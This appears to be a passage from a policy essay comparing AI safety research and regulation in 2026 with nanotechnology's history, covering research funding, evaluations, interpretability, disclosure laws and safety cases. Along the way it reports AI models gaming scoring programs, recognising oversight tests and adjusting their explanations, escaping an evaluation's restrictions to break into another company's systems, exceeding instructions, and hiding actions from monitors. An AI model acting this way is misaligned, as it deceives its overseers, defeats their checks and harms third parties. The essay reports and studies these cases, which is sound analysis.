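European policy is moving from nanomaterials to "advanced materials", a wider group that includes products with several nanoscale parts. NIA reports that the European Commission consulted on an Advanced Materials Act planned for 2026, and the OECD (2026) covers such materials in its survey of members' policies. These materials raise the problem of definition again. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that a single complex nanomaterial can count under REACH as a substance, a mixture or a finished article, depending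 on the context, and each category has different duties.

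## Does AI risk research trail deployment in the same way?

Safety papers make up a far larger share of AI research than they did of nanotechnology research in 2005, and AI companies now test some models before selling them. But AI risk research still trails deployment in other ways. By the time researchers publish a careful experiment, companies have usually replaced the models in it, and the standard tests contain too few tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Outsiders also cannot check how much the companies spend on safety.

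### Counting the papers

The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers in 2019, of which nine were about AI safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999, or about one in twelve, were about safety. Choi and Ramachandran's figures for nanotechnology in 2005 give a share of about one in 470.

These conference figures come from a language model that classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. The task was to separate the safety of advanced AI from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and factual errors, and there is no sharp line between them. Other counts draw the line elsewhere or start from a different body of research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, includes work on gender bias and on data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a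 model learns from. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and counts papers on reliability as well as safety.

| Papers counted | Period | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research, broad definition of safety (ETO) | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| Generative AI, safety and reliability (Strauss and colleagues) | January 2020–March 2025 | 12.5% |
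| Three main conferences, safety of advanced AI | 2022 | 1.0% |
| Three main conferences, safety of advanced AI | 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% |

The absolute numbers differ even more than the shares. ETO counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, while the conference count includes only 114 from 2019 to 2022. Part of the gap arises because most AI papers never go to these three conferences, but the definition of safety clearly matters too. The conference series is the most useful of the three sources for following a trend, because it applies one definition throughout. In that series, the share was still 1.5 per cent in 2023, and most of the growth came later.

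More papers do not necessarily mean more answers, as Krug found with nanosafety. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the whole conference series, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended. Only 55 test for dangerous capabilities, and three are about biological risks. The papers fall into 17 subjects, none of which is how people use AI models once they are on sale. GAO noticed a similar gap in 2006, when only five of the 97 nanotechnology projects it confirmed were about measuring exposure. The gap in AI research as a whole may be smaller, since social scientists and doctors who study the use of AI usually publish elsewhere.

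### Staff and money

Roughly 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety research in 2022, and another 100 on policy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2025 are 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Organisers of fellowship programmes expected to train a further 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many programmes reject more than 97 per cent of applicants. The field therefore does not seem to be limited by a lack of willing people, although many fellows are beginners and not all will find research posts.

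Companies can change these numbers quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. That is about a sixth of the estimated number of technical safety researchers in the world a year earlier. But the projects also include security work, such as making it harder for thieves to copy a model. This work is valuable but doesn't show how dangerous the model is, so not all of these people are doing AI risk science.

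Philanthropists pay for much of the research outside the companies. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what individual funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. The total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $354 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million.

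Together these three funders would provide a little under half a billion dollars in 2026. This is a rough sum, because it assumes that Longview provides as much in the second half of the year as in the first, and it may include grants for policy, training or other causes. It also leaves out Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the funder that the conference papers credit most often.

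Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the *Financial Times*'s count. Half a billion dollars is less than 0.1 per cent of that, but the comparison is as misleading as setting nanotechnology's safety budget against the value of every product that contained a nanomaterial. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power supplies that last for years and mostly serve customers, while a research grant pays largely for salaries. The companies' own safety researchers also use some of those chips.

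A company's research spending would be a fairer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and its own internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the philanthropic half billion equals about 4 per cent of what Anthropic would spend on this computing in a year. This is close to the 3 per cent that the NNI reported for safety in 2006, but the similarity means little because the 4 per cent compares outside donors' money with a single company's computing costs.

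There is no public figure for how much of the $5.93 billion paid for safety research. Anthropic treats its computers as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. GAO could correct the NNI's figures because it could read the project descriptions and question the agencies. Nobody has published a similar list of projects for a leading AI company, so outsiders cannot make even a disputable estimate of the share spent on safety research.

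Funding for AI safety research outside the companies also depends on their success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to this funding if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. The companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation are among the main donors, and Chen suspects that other large donors also have much of their wealth in AI. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, because safety funding may matter much less after an AI crash. Public funding for nanosafety research, by contrast, did not depend on sales of nanotubes.

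### Is capability work counted as safety?

GAO found that about a sixth of the money reported for nanotechnology safety went to projects that were not clearly about risk. This problem is harder in AI, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it easier to sell. Interpretability also has commercial uses. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company would try to gain an advantage from it in industries where customers value an explanation.

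Estimates of AI safety funding depend heavily on how they classify companies such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Its only intended product is a safe system that surpasses human intelligence, and it plans to advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting all $8 billion as safety funding would give a sum about 16 times the three philanthropic funders' combined total for 2026. Excluding all of it would also be wrong if some of the staff are working on alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with human values and intentions.

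Attempts to measure the companies' output do not settle whether AI risk research trails deployment. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title alone how likely the work was to be about safety. This is a quick way to track what companies publish, but a title cannot show whether a project mainly reduced a risk or improved a product. Companies also publish only part of their work.

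The evidence shows that safety and capability work overlap, and that a loose definition could greatly inflate the totals. It does not show how much capability work companies present as safety work. The grades that Maynard's team used for nanotechnology would suit AI better than a yes-or-no label. A test for biological dangers would be "highly relevant", and training that makes a model more obedient might be of "substantial" or "some" relevance. Graders would need access to the projects. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies now make more than 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the most capable models are the least transparent.

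### Eight weeks in a laboratory, six months to publication

An experiment on biological risk provides the clearest measurement of delay. AI models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. But high scores don't establish that the models help an untrained person do lab work, much as a result in a dish of cells may not hold in an animal.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the trial measured something closer to hazard than to risk.

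The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They had to complete five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to make was a modified one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

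The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show much about that outcome. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

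Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

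The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score has recently grown by about 14 points a year. At that pace the best score would have risen by about 7 points while the researchers analysed and wrote up their results. That is nearly the difference between the scores of OpenAI's o1 (released in December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

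Six months is quick by the standards of nanotechnology. Rats had to breathe nanotubes for two years before Kasai and colleagues could count the tumours, and it took almost three years for someone to publish the missing control for the fullerene experiment. But the MWCNT-7 result still applies today, and factories may use the same material for decades. By contrast, an official who reads the biology trial in late 2026 learns about models more than a year old.

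Some of the trial's findings will become outdated sooner than others. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles came from a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Better instructions from a newer model would not necessarily remove the need for practice.

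Some of the delay also improved the work. The researchers registered their analysis before learning which group each participant was in, which kept them from choosing a method because it gave a striking answer. They could perhaps have published the main result within weeks and the rest later. A permanent laboratory that repeated the same tasks with each new generation of models would save more time, because the design, staff and comparison group would already be in place.

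### Measuring the strongest models

Most AI evaluations need no laboratory and take hours or days. Their problem is more like the one toxicologists had with nanoparticles, whose properties interfered with the tests meant to measure them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on the tasks it gives models, and a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people two hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

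With only five tasks, a model that completes three has a success rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive, because people have to do them first. If METR wanted 20 new tasks that each take a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 9,600 hours, or almost five years of one person's time. Sixty people could finish in a month, however, so money could speed up this work, unlike a two-year study of rats.

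Cheating makes the result even less certain. Models sometimes find a flaw in the scoring program and use it to pass without doing the task. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of work, if it counts as success. Neither choice is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and finding the flaw can take considerable skill.

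Faults in the tests can also distort the scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. Such checks make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes them look stronger than they are. Nanoparticles had likewise distorted tests on cells in both directions.

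A more serious difficulty arises when a model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its best-aligned model so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra. But when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise that it was being watched and changed its written explanations accordingly. OpenAI adds that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

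This matters for the first result. If a hypothetical model misbehaves in 20 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of only 4 per cent. Nothing in OpenAI's figures shows that this explains Astra's improvement. The model may really behave better, but the score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

AI testers have one great advantage over toxicologists: they can repeat a test cheaply. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. For a product that people use 10 million times a day, that could still mean 30,000 failures daily. A million tests without a failure would lower that limit to 30 a day, and no toxicologist could afford to run that many tests on rats. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves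 the same way in both, and repeating the tests cannot establish either condition.

### Explaining what happens inside a model

If a model's behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide, researchers would like to examine its internal workings instead. Amodei argued for this in 2025, writing that trying to detect deception by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative but are clearly unreliable.

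Most neurons, the basic units of a language model, respond to many unrelated words and concepts, because this lets the model represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. To separate the concepts, they use a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activity of many neurons as combinations, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these combinations, called features, match ideas that a person can name, such as hedging or hesitation.

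Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most 3 per cent of them. They could also strengthen a feature, and when they did this with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

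Researchers then traced how features act on one another in groups called circuits. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin." Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Anthropic also tried the methods on a practical problem. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That was encouraging, but the fault was planted and the teams knew to look for one. A fault that arises by accident in a much larger model may be harder to spot.

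Based on this progress, Amodei announced a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected the full equivalent of a medical scan for AI to take five to ten years. He also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so even if both forecasts were right, it could arrive several years before the scan.

The results since then have been mixed. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that over the previous year it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models fully (Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). It now chooses specific safety problems and tests whether its methods help. The team had earlier reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Its change of strategy suggests that a catalogue of features was less useful for safety than many people had hoped,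 though one group's decision does not prove that the larger ambition is impossible.

In September 2026 Amodei listed interpretability among four areas that needed more time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his view that current methods remain limited. The deadline for his 2027 target has not passed, but it will be hard to tell whether the target has been met, because he did not define "reliably" or "most". The five grand challenges for nanotechnology were also vague in places, though many of them named an instrument or a test that somebody could check for.

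There is also reason to doubt that any method will offer certainty, because a large model is a complicated system that people use in unforeseen situations, and researchers are rarely very confident about a complex property of such a system. Interpretability could still be valuable if it catches some faults that behavioural tests miss. Using it to certify a model as safe would require much stronger results than anyone had published by late 2026.

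Toxicologists had one advantage over AI researchers. They understood the way long fibres injure the lung before anyone sold a nanotube, so they knew which nanotubes to suspect. AI researchers have no comparably tested rule for predicting which features of a model's design or training will make it dangerous.

### Testing before release, and the evidence dilemma

Most nanomaterials went on sale without any toxicity test of the product itself. AI companies do better on this point. When OpenAI launched Astra, it already had results on the model's alignment, including unfavourable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's have also started work at Anthropic and will examine training as well as finished models.

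Most of the published evidence still comes from AI developers. Stanford HAI points out that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. The biology trial is a useful exception, because no company that sold the models designed or judged it.

Testing before release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test itself exposed other people to harm before anyone had bought the product. Nanotubes in a manufacturer's laboratory endanger the staff, but they are unlikely to reach another company's premises. For AI, the lag should therefore be measured from the day a company first lets a capable model act on a computer, which may be well before the model goes on sale.

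Governments are still collecting basic information about AI's risks. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026, commissioned a report at its first meeting on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. The British government also asked for its report on nanotechnology after products were already on sale.

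AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". It is a version of the Collingridge dilemma with a shorter timetable. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm may come first.

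In February 2026, for example, an official could have read the biology trial as a reason not to restrict AI models, because the models had not significantly increased the number of people who completed the work. Another official could have replied that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling and that the models had already improved. Both would have been right about the evidence. A larger trial would not show whether it is worse to restrict safe models or to leave dangerous ones unrestricted.

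*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that some of the delay was unavoidable. When a pause in AI development was proposed in 2023, Amodei writes, models could not carry out long tasks or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks that current models are a rich source of evidence, and that an extra year or two to study them would now be well spent. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for this purpose.

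Amodei's argument that waiting would have achieved little is convincing for alignment, since nobody can examine a behaviour that does not exist yet. But he has an interest in that conclusion, because he runs a company that sold models throughout those years. The argument also does not apply to the measuring instruments, because work on them did not require a more powerful model. In 2023 METR or a government could have paid people to complete and time month-long tasks, auditors could have looked for faulty checks in the programming problems as soon as companies relied on them, and a laboratory could have measured how often novices succeed without AI.

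## Which of nanotechnology's remedies has AI tried?

Critics of nanotechnology's slow safety research asked for a reserved budget, compulsory disclosure, public testing, agreed test methods, and evidence of safety before sale. By December 2026, AI companies and governments had tried some version of each. They had gone furthest with disclosure, which several laws required, and had done much less to reserve money for risk research or to agree on how to test a model.

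### Reserved funding

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They listed the research areas the money should support but, like the campaigners who wanted 10 per cent for nanotechnology, did not derive the share from the cost of particular studies.

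Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power in its AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, and the same share applied to the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, safety work received about $360 million of computing, compared with almost $2 billion if its share had been a third.

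Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of what the company counted as safety work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. The NNI's safety total shrank by almost a fifth when GAO auditors read the project descriptions, so Anthropic's 6 per cent could also change if outsiders checked it.

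OpenAI tried a quota earlier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the company's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The pledge also covered a fixed stock of computing power, which made it smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's main scenario, the total is 16 times as large after two years, and 20 per cent of the original is 1.25 per cent of the new total. A fixed sum suited nanotechnology, but in a field that grows this fast, a share of the current total offers better protection, despite the risk of relabelling.

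Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also offers a way to estimate what a larger share would buy. His model company uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Its safety knowledge grows in proportion to

**½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5%)**

Half of the learning therefore continues without dedicated computing, and each addition to the safety budget speeds learning less than the one before. If the company gives safety a third of its research computing and takes the extra from capability research, safety's share of all computing rises from 5 to about 18 per cent. By Gan's equations, the company then learns only about 46 per cent faster, and it reaches the model's final level of capability after 19.8 months instead of 18.

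These numbers depend on a learning formula that Gan assumed rather than measured. Diminishing returns are still plausible, because when nanosafety budgets rose, most of the resulting papers gave no clear answer. A quota would probably achieve more if part of it paid for specific measurements, such as repeating the biology trial with each new generation of models.

### Disclosure

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. California made similar commitments mandatory with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes comparable duties from January 2027, and Illinois has its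 own measure, SB 315. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI supported all three and wants other states to adopt the same safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules in one document, so the company has not needed a separate plan for each government.

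California's law took effect two and a half years after the White House promises, while the EPA took 11 years to produce its reporting rule for nanomaterials. But like the EPA's rule, California's law does not prescribe which tests companies must run. It mostly asks them to describe their own precautions and assessments. It also does not require figures on how many people use a model and for what purpose, the nearest equivalent to the tonnages in France's nanomaterial register. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it has supported the state disclosure laws but that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

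These laws must also define which models they cover, and most do so by the number of calculations used in training. California's threshold is 10²⁶, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations therefore falls under the EU's stricter duties but not under California's. The number of calculations is easier to check than the size of particles in a powder, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can improve a model after training or train a smaller one more efficiently.

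The federal government, meanwhile, has been opposing state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

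In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Agreeing to independent assessments goes further than a duty to publish plans, but the government cannot penalise a company that stops cooperating.

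The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her party had just won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, and any bill still pending when the new members take office in January must be reintroduced.

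Industry has a fair argument for a single national law. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), trade association head Matt Schruers said conflicting definitions and duties could be especially costly for small firms. This matters less for frontier rules, which apply to only a few very large developers. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress wants one rule, Trahan's approach at least keeps state duties in place until a stronger federal one exists.

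### Public testing bodies

Britain refused to fund a centre for nanoparticle research in 2005, but in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, it announced a public institute to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the measurement agency that developed reference materials for nanotechnology. Both institutes examine some models before release. They give their governments in-house experts, which American regulators of nanomaterials often lacked.

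Neither institute was founded with a legal right to demand access to a model. Companies provide access by agreement and can influence what the testers see and when. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself and request access, including to source code. It has had its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little evidence of how well it can use them.

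Private evaluators also do some of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers) could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

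On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Under Apollo's terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

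OpenAI has given access to critics who can publish unfavourable findings, which is already better than the EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme, in which only four companies offered to take part in new testing. But OpenAI chose these evaluators, agreed the terms with them and can decline to renew the arrangement. New toxicity tests on nanomaterials were done mainly where a regulator could withhold permission to sell. Public institutes would have similar power over AI developers only if a law let them choose which models to test and required developers to cooperate.

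### Shared test standards

AI has no body that does what the OECD does for chemical testing. OpenAI's governance framework cites ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but the standard does not specify how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. By September 2026, California's legislature had passed bills on the people who would apply such standards, covering the designation of independent assessors and the registration and independence of AI auditors. Independence is valuable, but two honest auditors may still reach different results if they use different tests.

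OpenAI has also proposed a common measure of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

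Comparing companies' models is harder than this suggests, because models split text into pieces called tokens and companies split it differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability, e⁻³⁰⁰, to a whole passage. The first divides it into 100 tokens, so its perplexity is e³, or about 20. The second divides it into 200, so its perplexity is e¹·⁵, or about 4.5. The second looks far better, although both predict the passage equally well. Toxicologists had the same trouble with units of dose, and the solution is similar. Testers can calculate the score per character, provided that they all use the same text and report their method.

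InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports two further problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even a perfect measure of prediction would be little help in judging whether a model deceives its users.

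The OECD took 17 years to agree on a guideline for particle size. AI standards should take less time, because laboratories can repeat most tests within days. But a fixed set of test problems goes out of date quickly as models improve or are trained on the answers. Rules on how to test may last longer than the tests. Such rules could require testers to state which tools a model had, how many attempts it made, how they dealt with cheating, and whether the model recognised the test. Nanosafety papers often lacked the equivalent details.

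### Evidence before training and release

Most leading AI companies now have policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve, the first from September 2023. Such a policy might require better protection against theft before a company trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies can also rewrite these policies, a weakness shared by DuPont's voluntary framework for nanomaterials. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's lead author says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors made no similar commitments, but accepts that the company was responsible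 for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

A stricter approach is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Bengio and colleagues had proposed requiring frontier developers to make one with falsifiable claims. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to check the argument. This would shift the burden of proof to the company, as REACH did for chemicals.

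OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied the idea before release. It said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, which can teach it to cheat. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

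卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team writes its argument, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and again before release.

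A safety case can only be as good as the measurements behind it. If a developer had argued in early 2026 that its models gave novices no important help with laboratory biology, its best evidence would have been the randomised trial, which was too small to settle the question. Some arguments rest on weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based a judgement about its Opus 4.6 model mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. An informed opinion is better than no evidence, but employees may have an interest in the answer.

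OpenAI has shown that an internal review can stop a release. In September it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Altman said that the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. Internal review would face a harder test with a model that customers badly wanted and whose danger was still uncertain.

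### Does delay buy research time?

Companies also stopped or postponed work several times in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) covers the first pause below.

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Began on 28 August |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
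| September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, though OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base |
| November | The first stage of training for Anthropic's new frontier models | Delayed by at least six weeks |

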